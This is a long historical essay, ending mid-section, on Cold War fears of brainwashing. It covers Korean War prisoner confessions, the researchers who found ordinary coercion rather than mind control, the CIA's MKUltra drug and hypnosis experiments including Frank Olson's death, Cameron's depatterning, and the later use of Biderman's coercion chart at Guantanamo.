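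The following evening Harris has to stand again. By now he has guessed what the officer wants to hear about, and he says he can't be certain what was in every bomb he dropped. This is true and seems harmless, and it gets him a blanket. A few days later he says it again and gets nothing, so he adds a date. The officer shouts that the date is wrong, then nods when Harris tries another. Over the next two months Harris supplies a target, the name of the man who briefed him and an apology. Some of these get him a meal or a night's sleep, and others get him another night of standing. In January, still knowing that none of it happened, he copies out the finished text and reads it to a camera.

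It would be hard to say when Harris broke. Farber and colleagues thought the idea of a "breaking point" was misleading, because people give way by degrees and usually keep resisting where they can. The officer does not need to understand the theory, since, as they point out, animal trainers and side-show barkers are often very good at managing behaviour without being psychologists.

Their account is plausible, but they developed it after the confessions. They extrapolated from laboratory experiments to prisoners they could not experiment on, and they could not predict who would hold out longest. Hinkle and Wolff report that some men endured months of brutality while others gave in almost at once, and that Air Force researchers found no link between resistance and rank, education, religion or length of service. The studies also shared evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it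 seems. Farber and colleagues relied on Biderman's earlier work, and Hinkle and Wolff used Army and Air Force material.

### How the popular claim holds up

Hinkle and Wolff also had other sources, so their report is the best of the three for judging whether Communist states had a new scientific technique. They were consultants to the Defense Department, and experts they could not name told them how Communist police forces trained and operated. They also examined people recently released from Communist prisons, including some who had cooperated and some who said they had not. They observed some of these former prisoners for weeks, checked on them again over several months, and talked to their families and friends. Readers can't check the anonymous testimony, but the medical examinations and the former prisoners' accounts did not depend on it.

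They found that the interrogation methods came from police practice, not from Pavlov's laboratory as others had imagined. The tsar's secret police had already held suspects indefinitely in filthy cells, fed them badly and questioned them continuously. That force ended with the tsar's fall in 1917, but the Bolsheviks set up their own soon after they took power and probably employed many of the same jailers. They refined the old methods, added long political persuasion by the interrogator, and had all the essentials in place before the Moscow trials. Soviet interrogators attended a special school, but it taught no psychology, psychiatry, pharmacology or physiology, and the instructors despised academic theories of the mind. Even the sinister habit of questioning people at night reportedly began because the early secret police were too busy during the day. Biderman reached the same conclusion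 about the methods used in Korea, though audiences kept asking him whether he had missed something.

The belief that the method worked on almost anyone was closer to the truth, at least for compliance. More than half of the 78 aviators did not confess, but the war ended before the interrogators had finished with many prisoners. Farber and colleagues concluded that a man reduced to extreme debility, dependency and dread probably could not resist indefinitely if he survived. Hinkle and Wolff thought that nearly all prisoners would accept some way of ending the pressure if it was long and skilful enough, though a few refused until they became delirious. Ordinary methods could therefore make even brave men comply, provided that the captor controlled when they ate, slept and spoke to another person.

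There is much less evidence that the method changed beliefs. Schwable, Evans and the others took back their confessions as soon as they were free. Farber and colleagues attributed this to the return to familiar surroundings, which restored a man's usual ways of thinking and feeling. Hinkle and Wolff found some real changes in belief among people who spent years in Chinese prisons. Hearing only one side for years was enough, without any assault on the mind, to give even sceptical prisoners false beliefs about current events. Most of them corrected these errors within months by talking to friends and reading back issues of newspapers and magazines.

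Permanent conversion was rarer still. Hinkle and Wolff studied some of the Western civilians who had left Chinese prisons praising their captors. These people spoke fluent Chinese, had few ties at home, had rebelled against their parents' way of life and had chosen to stay in China after the revolution. Most had sympathised with socialism for years. They remained openly pro-Communist for up to several months after their release, and then most returned to roughly their earlier views.

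Hinkle and Wolff compared these changes to conversions at a religious revival, most of which soon fade, though a few last for life. Their follow-ups covered only months, so they could not say how many of the changes would last. Schein's later interviews with former prisoners show that a few did.

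## Why did the fear outlast the findings?

Researchers who studied the returned prisoners found ordinary coercion and almost no converts. In November 1956 Biderman told a meeting of doctors in New York that audiences had often not believed these findings. They asked him whether there was "nothing more to it than this" and whether he was sure he had not missed something.

They also reasonably asked whether people could be manipulated so easily. Ordinary police methods had been enough to get false confessions, and Biderman said the Chinese interrogators' success had tripled as they gained experience. His listeners had good reason to keep fearing coercion, but it is harder to explain why people kept believing in a special method of changing minds.

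The fear lasted partly because people used the word "brainwashing" so loosely. Those who asked Biderman how many airmen had confessed usually equated confessing with being brainwashed, and in that sense his own research proved that brainwashing was real. Someone could therefore start from the true fact that prisoners had complied and go on believing, wrongly, that they had been converted. Even the CIA's secret 1956 study, *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, complained about "uncritical use of the term".

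The official correction was muddled too. *POW* (1955), the report of the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, told the public that the captors had not brainwashed most of the men, had not drugged them, and had sincerely converted only an "infinitesimal" percentage. But it also said that interrogators had used brainwashing to get some confessions, and it listed "Pavlov Dogs" treatment among the methods.

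### Brainwashing as an excuse

The idea of brainwashing let people explain a prisoner's conduct without calling him a traitor. *Brainwashing: Psychology or Demonology?*, a 1957 article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, says much of the public and the press thought it "unthinkable for even a single American to fall for Communist propaganda" unless something had overpowered him. The literary scholar Timothy Melley, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, calls brainwashing "a story that we tell to explain something we can't otherwise explain".

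Brainwashing was useful as an excuse. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War said that the services had not court-martialled anyone where there was evidence of duress or brainwashing. It described one enlisted man who had asked to run a spy network against his fellow prisoners, and remarked, "No 'brainwashing' here." The committee treated brainwashing and guilt as alternatives, and the family of a man under suspicion would naturally prefer brainwashing as the explanation.

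The men did not always want brainwashing as an excuse. David Hawkins, the youngest of the 21 who refused to go home, rejected the label in 1953. In 2014 he met the historians Sarah Marks and Daniel Pick in Los Angeles, a meeting they describe in *Lessons from the 1950s on mind control*. He told them about his troubled childhood, his taste for adventure and his annoyance that officials had taken his return for granted, and said that going to China had been almost a "spur of the moment" decision. Later in life he gave the idea of brainwashing some credence. By then psychiatrists and journalists had been offering him explanations for decades, so his change of mind is weak evidence about what happened in the camp.

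This account fits the years just after the war, when Americans were arguing about whom to punish. It does not explain how the fear began, because no American needed an excuse for Cardinal Mindszenty's confession. It also does not explain why the idea of brainwashing was still popular in the 1960s, long after most of the prisoners' cases had closed.

### Anti-Communist politics

American officials and academics were describing Communists as people with captive minds before Hunter published his article in September 1950. The historian Jennifer Miller gives two examples in Perspectives Daily (2019). In July 1949 Walter Eells, a professor of education at Stanford, argued that party members "are not free to think" and so could not be allowed to teach in universities. In April 1950 NSC 68, a government strategy paper that proposed a huge military build-up, warned that Communism required its followers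 to surrender their individuality.

Brainwashing supplied a mechanism for something these people already believed, and they had little reason to give up the belief when psychologists rejected the mechanism. The label was also convenient because people who used it didn't have to answer an opposing ideology's arguments. As Marks and Pick point out, it let them treat that ideology as little more than mass hypnosis.

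Political campaigners kept the subject in front of the public. The House Committee on Un-American Activities invited Hunter to speak in March 1958, after the main studies contradicting him had been published. Ronald Reagan narrated Film Consultants of California's film *The Ultimate Weapon*, which used the prisoners' story to raise the question of what viewers could do to stop socialism and Communism in their own communities. Massimo Introvigne's *Brainwashing* also blames a massive CIA propaganda effort.

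But anti-Communists did not need the idea of brainwashing. Reagan's film also warned that a lack of moral fibre could lead ordinary soldiers astray, and that lesson worked just as well if the Chinese had no special technique. Politics helps explain why Americans kept hearing about the prisoners, but it explains less well why so many Americans believed in mind control.

### Films and magazines

In "The Image of 'Brainwashing'" (1962), which Holmes summarises, Biderman thought the research had improved serious discussion. Western writers had stopped describing "how strange people responded to a strange technique" and had begun to describe fairly ordinary people responding to fairly ordinary techniques. He was frustrated that the public still fantasised about what had happened to the prisoners.

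The film *The Manchurian Candidate* came out the same year. It was based on Richard Condon's 1959 novel about an American sergeant whose captors in Korea turn him into an assassin who kills on command and remembers nothing afterwards. Introvigne credits the novel and the film with making "brainwashing" a household word.

Holmes thinks brainwashing stayed on screen partly because studios needed plots that would sell, not simply because audiences preferred nonsense to science. In the 1950s, mainstream films about brainwashing, such as *The Prisoner* (1955) and *The Rack* (1956), were mostly presented as accounts of what had really happened in Communist prisons. Then television and other pastimes drew people away from the cinema, and studios looked for formulas that would bring them back. The first James Bond film succeeded in 1962, and its many imitators found brainwashing an easy plot to reproduce.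 By the end of the decade, brainwashing had appeared in *Star Trek*, *Batman* and *Doctor Who*. The British film *The Mind Benders* was an attempt to portray the effects of sensory deprivation realistically. It failed at the box office, partly because the censors restricted it to adults, and Holmes suspects that isolation chambers were also dull to look at.

Holmes's history documents what studios made, but viewers may have enjoyed a brainwashing machine on *Batman* without believing that such machines existed. The fear was also well established before the fantastical films appeared, so the films probably did more to keep the image of brainwashing familiar than to persuade anyone that it was real.

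The small readership of academic journals also cannot fully explain why the fear lasted. The people who questioned Biderman had heard the findings from the researchers themselves, and journalists sometimes reported the findings too. In October 1957 the *New Yorker* published a long article by Eugene Kinkead on the Army's research. *American Troops in Korea* (Harrington, 1958) quotes Kinkead as writing that Army psychiatrists had discovered nothing "that could properly be called brainwashing". But Kinkead also gave readers a new reason for alarm, claiming that the prisoners had behaved disgracefully.

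### A technique nobody could find

Biderman could not rule out that he had missed something. He could list everything the airmen remembered, but someone who believed in a secret technique could reply that it had affected their memories too. Secrecy on both sides made such suspicions hard to settle, and Williams writes that partly substantiated reports of enemy research made the CIA more paranoid.

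Failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist if the search was likely to succeed. The researchers had searched widely, and so few Americans had refused to go home that any hidden conversion technique the Chinese used in the camps must have worked very badly. Studies of returned prisoners could not rule out a better technique that the Chinese had not used, but there was no evidence of one. A cautious official could reasonably have kept the possibility in mind, though he should have thought it much less likely than he did in 1953.

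People in the same period also feared another influence that its victims could not notice. In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had tested subliminal advertising at a cinema in New Jersey. He said that for six weeks he had flashed messages on the screen telling people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second, too short for anyone to see. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent.

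In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tried the idea by flashing "Phone now" 352 times during a popular television programme. Telephone use did not go up, according to a 1992 review by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis. The broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, and none of the nearly 500 who wrote in got it right. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. They had presumably heard about the popcorn and felt the effect they expected.

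In 1962 Vicary told the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful and had done no research beyond what he needed to file for a patent. The fear survived even though Vicary, unlike Hunter, had withdrawn his claim. In 1973 Wilson Bryan Key had a bestseller with *Subliminal Seduction*, in which he claimed to see the word "sex" in the ice cubes of a gin advertisement. The following year the Federal Communications Commission sensibly declared subliminal broadcasting contrary to the public interest, whether or not it worked, because it was meant to deceive.

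### The charge that the prisoners were weak

Some people who rejected the brainwashing explanation raised another alarm. Kinkead wrote that one prisoner in three had been guilty of some sort of collaboration, and he expanded his article into a book with the Army's help. Kirkus Reviews summarised the book's argument as "wholesale collaboration" in Korea after irreproachable conduct in every earlier American war. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War had already published Civil War figures that contradict this history. About 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Confederate forces, and about 5,450 Confederate prisoners joined the Union army.

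William Mayer, an Army psychiatrist, took the subject to the public. In January 1957, a California radio station broadcast his hour-long talk, *The New Weapon of Brain-Washing*. In a speech to civilians in San Francisco, Mayer said that the Chinese method was an "excellent educational system" rather than torture. He was disturbed by how the American prisoners had responded. He said they had no buddy system or escape committees, and described a hospital ward in Tokyo where 80 men who had lived together for years sat in silence. According to Mayer, the Chinese had to remove only five per cent of the prisoners to leave the rest without leaders.

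Schein had noticed the same withdrawal, but he attributed it to the Chinese isolating the men from one another. Mayer's five per cent is weak evidence for similar reasons. It is the share of men the captors chose to separate, and the rest had seen what happened to anyone who organised others. Mayer argued that comparing Korea with earlier wars was fair because prison camps are always harsh. But 38 per cent of the American prisoners in Korea died, which the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War called the worst toll since the Revolutionary War.

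Other speakers were less careful than Mayer. *Brainwashing in Korea* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, covers a talk that Colonel John Booth, an Air Force surgeon, gave to a civic club in North Carolina. Booth said that about 70 per cent of the captured soldiers had become traitors, and that about half of the 8,000 prisoners had simply lain down and died, mostly of "broken hearts". He contrasted them with 300 Turkish prisoners who had kept their discipline and cared for their sick.

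These figures are inconsistent with the official count and with each other. Half of 8,000 is 4,000 deaths, about 1,300 more than the official count. Seventy per cent of 8,000 is 5,600 traitors, so even if all 4,000 survivors had been traitors, 1,600 of the dead must have been traitors too. Booth also said that brainwashing had demoralised the men, and that they had informed on one another without the Communists laying a hand on them. The stronger the technique was, the less the men were to blame, but this apparently did not trouble him.

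The belief that the prisoners had been weak also appealed to the left. Michael Harrington, an American socialist, accepted Kinkead's picture of an "incredible breakdown" but blamed it on a war that nobody had explained to the soldiers. Since conservatives could use the breakdown to criticize soft living and Harrington could use it to criticize American foreign policy, they had little reason to ask whether it was as bad as Kinkead said.

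The government's main response was the Code of Conduct, which President Eisenhower issued in August 1955 on the committee's advice. Its six short articles required servicemen to resist, try to escape and keep faith with fellow prisoners. A captured man had to give his name, rank, service number and date of birth, and evade further questions "to the utmost of" his ability.

The committee had considered a very different policy, proposed by a writer in a popular magazine, of letting prisoners sign or broadcast anything the Communists wanted while the United States announced in advance that all such statements were worthless. That policy would have followed from the finding that nearly anyone can be made to comply. The committee found the idea repellent, and also objected that a prisoner who falsely confessed could lose his legal status and his chance of going home, because the Soviet Union and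 its allies had reserved the right to deny convicted war criminals the protection of the Geneva Conventions. The committee accepted that torture might push a man past his first line of resistance, and wanted the services to train him to fall back to others.

This was fairly sensible, but the committee went further. It had found almost no converts and thought the prisoners' record "seems fine indeed". Yet it blamed some men's passivity on their ignorance of American democracy and called on homes, schools and churches to do better. It also declared that every American was in the front line of a "war for the minds of men". Its evidence about ignorance came largely from former prisoners' opinions of one another, and it could not show that better-taught men would have resisted more.

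Biderman answered the critics in *March to Calumny* (1963). According to Time, he argued that American prisoners in Korea had behaved as well as prisoners generally do. He blamed the one-in-three figure on military officials who wanted to prove that the Army needed more discipline. By his count, only 12 of about 4,000 prisoners had succumbed to brainwashing, and most of the rest had come home strongly anti-Communist. He thought the Communists had their biggest propaganda success with Americans at home, who were quick to believe the worst of their own soldiers.

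His suspicion about the officials' motives may be right, but his objection to counting trivial acts as collaboration matters more, because it holds whatever their motives were. The book does not seem to have changed how people remembered the war. The historian Susan Carruthers, quoted in Screening the Past's *Cold War Captives*, suggests that most Americans remember Korea for the prisoners' "wholesale collapse in captivity".

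### Was it a panic?

Historians disagree about what to call the fear of brainwashing. *Cold War Panic and the Korean War Film* freely calls it a "panic" and treats *The Manchurian Candidate* as its high point. Williams notes that other scholars write of a brainwashing "scare", "idea" or "spectre", and often call it a cultural fantasy. He adds that, whatever its basis, the idea had real effects because scientists and intelligence officers acted on it. History Today's *Think About It*, a review of Pick's book, points out that the fear of reprogrammed minds "never disappeared", which makes it unlike most panics.

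Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, is less inclined to treat brainwashing as a delusion. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Your Mind Is Not Your Own* (2025), she says the prisoners found the Marxist lectures boring, but the journals they had to keep about their families and troubles gave the indoctrination emotional force. On this view, the Chinese did something to the prisoners that deserves a name, even if few prisoners became Communists.

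"Panic" seems a fair word for the belief that returning soldiers might be robots awaiting orders, which went far beyond the evidence and outlived its refutation. It is unfair to the people who rightly worried about what interrogators could make a prisoner say. The Code of Conduct was partly a reasonable response to that worry. But in the 1950s the same people often held both fears and called both "brainwashing".

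## What did the CIA's MKUltra programme look for, and what did it find?

MKUltra looked for drugs and other techniques that would let the CIA control what people said and did. As far as the surviving records show, it found ways to confuse people and make them ill, but no reliable way to make anyone tell the truth, carry out an order or adopt a new belief.

### From Bluebird to the 1977 hearing

The Navy began testing truth drugs in 1947, under the name Chatter, after hearing that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" with them. The CIA followed on 20 April 1950, when its director approved $65,515 for Project Bluebird. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that has published many of the surviving papers, describes the plan. Teams of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a lie-detector operator would question defectors and doubtful agents abroad while pretending to give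 them an ordinary lie-detector test. In August 1951 the CIA renamed the project Artichoke. The project's managers later agreed that they were looking for "means of control", which went well beyond better interrogation.

Allen Dulles approved MKUltra on 13 April 1953. Richard Helms, a senior official in the CIA's clandestine service, had proposed it, and Sidney Gottlieb, a chemist, ran it. Dulles let Gottlieb spend part of the technical staff's research budget without the usual contracts, because Helms had warned that scientists feared that signing anything would damage their reputations.

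The fullest official account is the U.S. Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), a hearing transcript with earlier Senate findings attached. Admiral Stansfield Turner, then the CIA director, told the senators about 149 subprojects. Fifty-six concerned drugs or alcohol, and at least six of those involved testing people without their knowledge. Eight dealt with hypnosis, four with magicians' tricks that might help an agent slip something into a drink, and one with extrasensory perception. The CIA often paid through private foundations, so most of the researchers did not know they were working for the agency.

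In 1963 an inspector on the staff of John Earman, the CIA's Inspector General, came across the secret drug tests. Earman recommended that the agency stop testing drugs on unwitting Americans. The CIA suspended those tests and gradually scaled back the programme over the following years. In January 1973 Gottlieb had the files destroyed on the orders of Helms, who was by then director.

Press reports led to two investigations in 1975, by a presidential commission under Nelson Rockefeller and a Senate committee under Frank Church. Both had to rely heavily on Earman's report. In March 1977, a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven boxes of MKUltra papers. A budget office had sent them to storage in 1970, so the people destroying the files had missed them. The boxes held mostly vouchers and spending approvals, which record much more about what the CIA paid for than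 about the results.

### LSD and truth drugs

In his 1953 proposal, Helms described a chemical that would temporarily disturb a person's mind without poisoning him. He thought it might help the CIA discredit people, get information from them or implant suggestions. LSD seemed the most promising candidate.

Researchers first gave LSD to people they called volunteers. At a federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, prisoners signed a general consent form and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. According to John Marks's history of the programme, the doctor in charge kept seven men on LSD for 77 days.

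Gottlieb's staff believed that such tests could not show how people would react if they did not know they had been drugged. They therefore recruited George White, a federal narcotics agent, who ran CIA apartments in New York and San Francisco under the name Morgan Hall. White or an associate would invite someone in, sometimes after meeting him in a bar, and put the drug in his food or drink. Someone from the CIA might watch through a one-way mirror. Gottlieb estimated in 1979 that about 40 of these tests took place, but no records survive to check his figure.

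The tests had almost no scientific value. White was not a trained observer, no doctor examined the subjects beforehand, and the testers usually lost touch with them after the first few hours. Earman found that some subjects had been ill for hours or days and that at least one had gone to hospital. He thought the tests might help agents practise slipping someone a drug and recognise its visible effects. Those skills fall far short of controlling a person.

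Police and psychiatrists had been trying older drugs for decades. A CIA paper from about 1960, which the agency later gave the U.S. Senate, reviews the published experiments. In one experiment, two psychiatrists at Fort Dix, New Jersey, gave the sedative sodium amytal to 17 soldiers who faced charges. They put each man to sleep and questioned him as he came round. Many confessed, but one described a child who did not exist, and another threatened to kill a stepfather who had been dead for a year. Afterwards, nine men stood by their confessions and eight took them back.

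Researchers at Yale tested sodium amytal on nine volunteers, who first told them about something shameful they had done and then invented a cover story. A second researcher questioned the drugged volunteers about the cover story. Those in good mental health could stick to the lie. The more neurotic ones confessed more easily, but sometimes to things they had never done.

Both studies were small, and the Fort Dix psychiatrists often had no independent way to check what the men said. But the results match what the court psychiatrists also cited in the paper had seen. The drugs made people talk more freely, but they mixed truth with fantasy and deliberate lies, and an interrogator could not tell which was which without other evidence. The paper concluded that "No such magic brew as the popular notion of truth serum exists." LSD was even less suitable, since anything a hallucinating prisoner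 said would be bizarre and very hard to assess.

### The death of Frank Olson

Frank Olson was an Army scientist who worked on germ weapons at Camp Detrick in Maryland. On 19 November 1953 he attended a meeting of Army and CIA scientists at a cabin on Deep Creek Lake. After dinner Gottlieb's deputy, Robert Lashbrook, put LSD in a bottle of Cointreau, and Olson drank some. About 20 minutes after the guests finished their glasses, Gottlieb told them what they had taken.

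By the following Monday Olson seemed seriously depressed. Lashbrook and Olson's superior, Vincent Ruwet, took him to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist who knew about LSD and had a CIA security clearance but had no degree in psychiatry. Early on 28 November Olson fell from the tenth-floor hotel room he was sharing with Lashbrook. Lashbrook told the police that he did not know why Olson had killed himself, and mentioned that Olson suffered from ulcers. The CIA helped Olson's family get death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD.

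People still disagree about how Olson died. The official finding was suicide, and investigators later concluded that the drug had contributed to it. Many people, including members of his family, doubt that he jumped. James Starrs, a forensic scientist who examined the exhumed body in 1994, thought a bruise above the left eye came from a blow before the fall, and he took it as a sign of murder. Lashbrook was the only other person in the room, and he had strong reasons to protect himself and the CIA, so his account can't settle the question. Accounts of the drugging also differ. A CIA official claimed that the Camp Detrick scientists had agreed that a test without warning would be desirable, but Ruwet remembered no such discussion and said the scientists would have objected strongly.

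Nobody disputes that the CIA drugged Olson without his knowledge and concealed it. The agency's general counsel called the failure to take reasonable precautions "culpable negligence". In February 1954 Dulles sent critical letters to Gottlieb and the official who had approved the experiment, but his deputy had Helms tell them that the letters were not reprimands and would not go on their files. The CIA continued to drug unwitting people for another nine years.

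### Hypnosis

CIA officers hoped that hypnosis would make a prisoner reveal secrets and then forget the interrogation, or make an agent carry out an order without knowing why. In 1952 an Artichoke team questioned two Russian agents the CIA suspected of being double agents. The team disguised the sessions as medical examinations and used both drugs and hypnosis. It reported that the operations were "entirely successful" and that one of the men had complete amnesia afterwards.

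This is weak evidence because the people who ran the sessions also judged the results, and a subject who suspected what was happening to him had good reason to say he remembered nothing. Around the same time, Artichoke's project director told his superior that his team lacked confidence in the available techniques and had found no new ones that offered a significant advantage.

In 1954 Morse Allen, who had led the Bluebird work, tried something closer to the plot of *The Manchurian Candidate*. According to Marks, Allen hypnotised a secretary and told her to stay asleep. He then hypnotised a second secretary and told her that if she could not wake the first, she would be angry enough to kill her. The second secretary picked up an unloaded pistol that Allen had left nearby, pulled the trigger, and afterwards seemed to remember nothing.

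Allen saw that this did not prove much. The woman was a volunteer in her own office, and she may well have sensed that her employer would not let her shoot a colleague. To show that hypnosis could produce an assassin, he would have needed someone who did not trust him and believed the danger was real. An expert cited in the CIA's truth-drug paper doubted that anyone could hypnotize a resistant person at all. According to an internal CIA memorandum, the technical division had followed the subject for ten years and considered hypnosis and the "general control of human behavior" not ready for operational use, with minor exceptions.

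### "Depatterning" in Montreal

Ewen Cameron came closer than anyone else to attempting brainwashing in Edward Hunter's sense. He directed the Allan Memorial Institute, a psychiatric hospital at McGill University, where he tried to treat mental illness by breaking down patients' disturbed habits of thought and then building healthier ones.

In the first stage, which Cameron called "depatterning", he combined long periods of drugged sleep with far more electroshock than psychiatrists normally used. He continued until the patient had lost much of her memory and no longer knew where she was. In the second stage, "psychic driving", he played her recorded messages over and over for weeks or months.

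Cameron had begun this work before the CIA took an interest. From 1957 to 1960 the agency gave him money through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a foundation it had set up to fund research on behaviour. Cameron may not have known where the money came from. His patients did not know, and they had come to the hospital for treatment rather than to take part in an experiment.

Many of Cameron's patients never fully recovered. When other doctors at the hospital followed up his former patients in the 1960s, about 60 per cent of those who answered still could not remember between six months and ten years of their lives before the treatment. One patient, Velma Orlikow, sued the CIA. Gottlieb, questioned under oath for her case in 1983, repeatedly said he could not remember the agency's dealings with Cameron. In 1988 the CIA paid $750,000 to settle with her and eight others.

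The follow-up had no comparison group, and some of the patients were already very ill when treatment began, so it cannot show exactly how much damage each part of the treatment did. Still, ordinary psychiatric illness does not usually erase years of memory. Cameron could destroy some of a patient's memories of her own life, but there is no good evidence that he could replace them with beliefs he chose.

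### The argument for the programme

The people who began this work thought they were defending their country. They reasoned that the Communists might already have a way to control minds, that the United States had none, and that Americans could not protect themselves against such a technique without developing it too.

They had some grounds for the first premise. The Rockefeller Commission traced the CIA's interest to reports that the Soviets were experimenting with drugs, and to speculation that drugs or hypnosis lay behind the confessions at Communist trials. In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote of "ample evidence" that the Communists were using drugs, physical duress and electric shock. He was right about the duress, but at a meeting the year before, American, British and Canadian officials had agreed that there was no conclusive evidence of a breakthrough in either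 the Soviet Union or the West.

They recommended research anyway, because the subject was so important that even small gains would be worth the effort. This was a reasonable case for a modest investigation, since a small chance of a very serious threat can justify some expense. But it gave the CIA no basis for deciding when to stop, because if the mere possibility of a Soviet technique justifies the work, finding no sign of one never counts against it.

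The CIA also didn't check alarming reports carefully enough. Its officials heard that the Soviets had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD, and one officer later told the Senate that he and his colleagues had been "literally terrified". According to Marks, the agency prepared to buy ten kilograms from the Swiss manufacturer, Sandoz, to keep it out of Soviet hands. But Sandoz had made only about 40 grams in all, and an American military attaché had apparently confused milligrams with kilograms.

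The second premise was true, since the United States had no technique for controlling minds. But as the years passed and the CIA's large, well-funded search failed to find one, it became clearer that the Soviets had probably not found much either, since they were working with the same drugs and the same human brains. Helms drew the opposite conclusion, and in November 1964 he warned the director that, without tests on unwitting people, the CIA was becoming less able to keep up with "Soviet advances in this field".

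The third premise was partly right. CIA officers might be captured, and Turner pointed out that China was holding two of them at the time and the Soviet Union one. The CIA's truth-drug paper suggested a trial run because an officer who had already felt a drug's effects would be less frightened by it. But that would only have required willing officers who knew what they were taking, so it could not justify drugging a stranger from a bar. Helms defended those tests by saying that the targets of real operations would not know they had been drugged, which is a reason to practise an attack. The Church Committee found that the defensive purpose had soon become secondary, and Turner agreed that the project had turned from defence to offence.

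### What the CIA knew by April 1956

Less than three years after Dulles approved MKUltra, two secret studies removed its original justification. One of them, "Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint", which the CIA completed in February 1956, drew on about a third of the more than 1,000 documents thought to exist on the subject. It found that police states had developed their methods by trial and error, without scientists, drugs, hypnosis or new psychological principles, and that victims would probably return to their old beliefs once back in normal surroundings.

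The other study was the classified version of Hinkle and Wolff's report on Communist interrogation. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, dates it to 2 April 1956. In the version they published that August, Hinkle and Wolff also traced the methods to ordinary police practice. Harold Wolff had done this work for Dulles himself, so the director could not easily ignore the findings as an outsider's.

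The February study still left a reason to continue. It said that the Communists had not made full use of psychology, and it included a chapter on how brainwashing might work if someone carried it through to the end. The study labelled this chapter hypothetical. But it also claimed that anyone who learned the principles could already brainwash people successfully, though nothing in the record it reviewed showed this. A CIA official could conclude from the study that the Communists had no secret weapon but that the United States might still build one.

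Wolff ran the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which paid for Cameron's work. According to the National Security Archive, he joined the CIA in looking for a combination of drugs and sensory deprivation that could erase a person's mind.

MKUltra also had aims that the studies did not address. An official who wanted a pill to knock out a guard or make a foreign politician behave strangely in public had no reason to care whether the Chinese used drugs in Korea. Secrecy also protected the programme, because most of the officials who could have asked whether the research still made sense did not know what it involved. Only two people in the technical division knew about all of it, and the inspectors who reviewed the division in 1957 missed the tests on unwitting people.

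Some people inside the CIA accepted the evidence. John Gittinger, an agency psychologist, told the senators that he and his colleagues had become fairly sure interrogators, not drugs, had produced the confessions. By 1961 or 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing by an exotic device did not exist, and he complained that the film of *The Manchurian Candidate* had "made something impossible look plausible". Turner told one senator that, as he understood it, the project had continued after the agency learned that foreign powers did not have the drug it had feared.

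### What officials said about the results

Earman reported in 1963 that, as of 1960, nobody knew of an effective knockout pill, truth serum, aphrodisiac or "recruitment pill", though he thought the use of drugs to support interrogation had made real progress. At the 1977 hearing, Turner accepted that the experiments had produced few useful results. Frank Laubinger, the employee who had found the seven boxes, said he knew of no drug from the programme that had ever reached operational use.

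Laubinger was probably wrong about that. The CIA's inspectors reported in 1957 that the agency had developed six drugs for field use and already given them to 33 people in six operations. The number grew substantially by 1963. But these figures show only that officers used the drugs. An interrogator who had drugged a prisoner would be inclined to credit the drug for anything useful the man said.

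Gottlieb gave the most sweeping denial. In his 1983 deposition, he said the idea that the programme had wanted to create a Manchurian Candidate was a fiction, and he blamed Marks for it. He may have been right that the programme never produced one. But Helms's proposal mentioned implanting suggestions and "other forms of mental control", and Artichoke's managers wrote openly of controlling individuals, so it is hard to believe that nobody was trying.

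Because the files were destroyed, no one can say how many people the CIA drugged or what became of them. The records would have been poor anyway, because Gottlieb's staff deliberately wrote little down. Helms later said the files were destroyed to spare outsiders who had helped the agency from embarrassment. One of Gottlieb's assistants objected to the destruction at the time because the research had cost millions of dollars and would be hard to reconstruct.

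The CIA probably did not destroy evidence of a major success, judging by the secret memoranda that survive from 1963 and 1964. Earman wanted the tests on unwitting Americans to stop, Helms wanted them to resume, and each was trying to persuade the director. If the programme had found a drug or technique that gave control over another person, Helms would have had every reason to mention it. Instead he complained that the agency was living with the "illusion of a capability". He had some reason to exaggerate the decline, but none to hide a success from his own director. Evidence of some minor technique may still have been lost with the files.

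### From the prison camps to Guantanamo

The research with the most lasting influence on interrogation used isolation rather than exotic drugs. In the early 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb, also at McGill, paid students to lie in a small room with their sight, hearing and touch muffled. Most gave up within a few days, and some began to hallucinate. His results fitted the returned prisoners' accounts and suggested that isolation alone could produce many of the effects people had attributed to secret science.

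The CIA (1963) drew on this kind of work in a secret interrogation manual known as KUBARK, after the agency's code name for itself. The manual states that one of its main purposes was to apply scientific findings to interrogation. It cites the isolation experiments and Farber, Harlow and West's paper on debility, dependency and dread, and turns that paper's explanation of why prisoners complied into advice for American interrogators.

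The manual did not claim to have a way of changing beliefs. It said that psychologists outside the Communist world had paid less attention to converting a prisoner so that he would cooperate willingly. It also warned that using outside pressure to manipulate people carried a grave risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Even so, according to the National Security Archive, the manual became the basis for interrogations in Vietnam and later under anti-Communist dictatorships in Latin America.

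American military trainers later used Biderman's list of coercive methods to teach interrogators. The armed forces had used studies of the Korean War prisoners to train their own men to withstand capture. In December 2002, trainers gave a class to interrogators at Guantanamo Bay, the American base in Cuba where the government was holding suspected terrorists, based on a chart of coercive techniques and their effects. The *New York Times* reported in 2008 that the chart was a word-for-word copy of the one in Biderman's 1957 article, with only the title, "Communist Coercive Methods for Eliciting Individual Compliance," removed.

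The trainers may not have known where the chart came from. It described how captors had obtained false confessions, but the interrogators at Guantanamo were supposed to find out the truth.

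## Did the sceptics of brainwashing go too far?

The sceptics mostly did not go too far. They were right that no religious group had a technique that could convert people against their will. But some of them took low recruitment as proof that the whole idea of brainwashing was baseless, and paid too little attention to how a group can keep members from leaving.

### From prison camps to new religions

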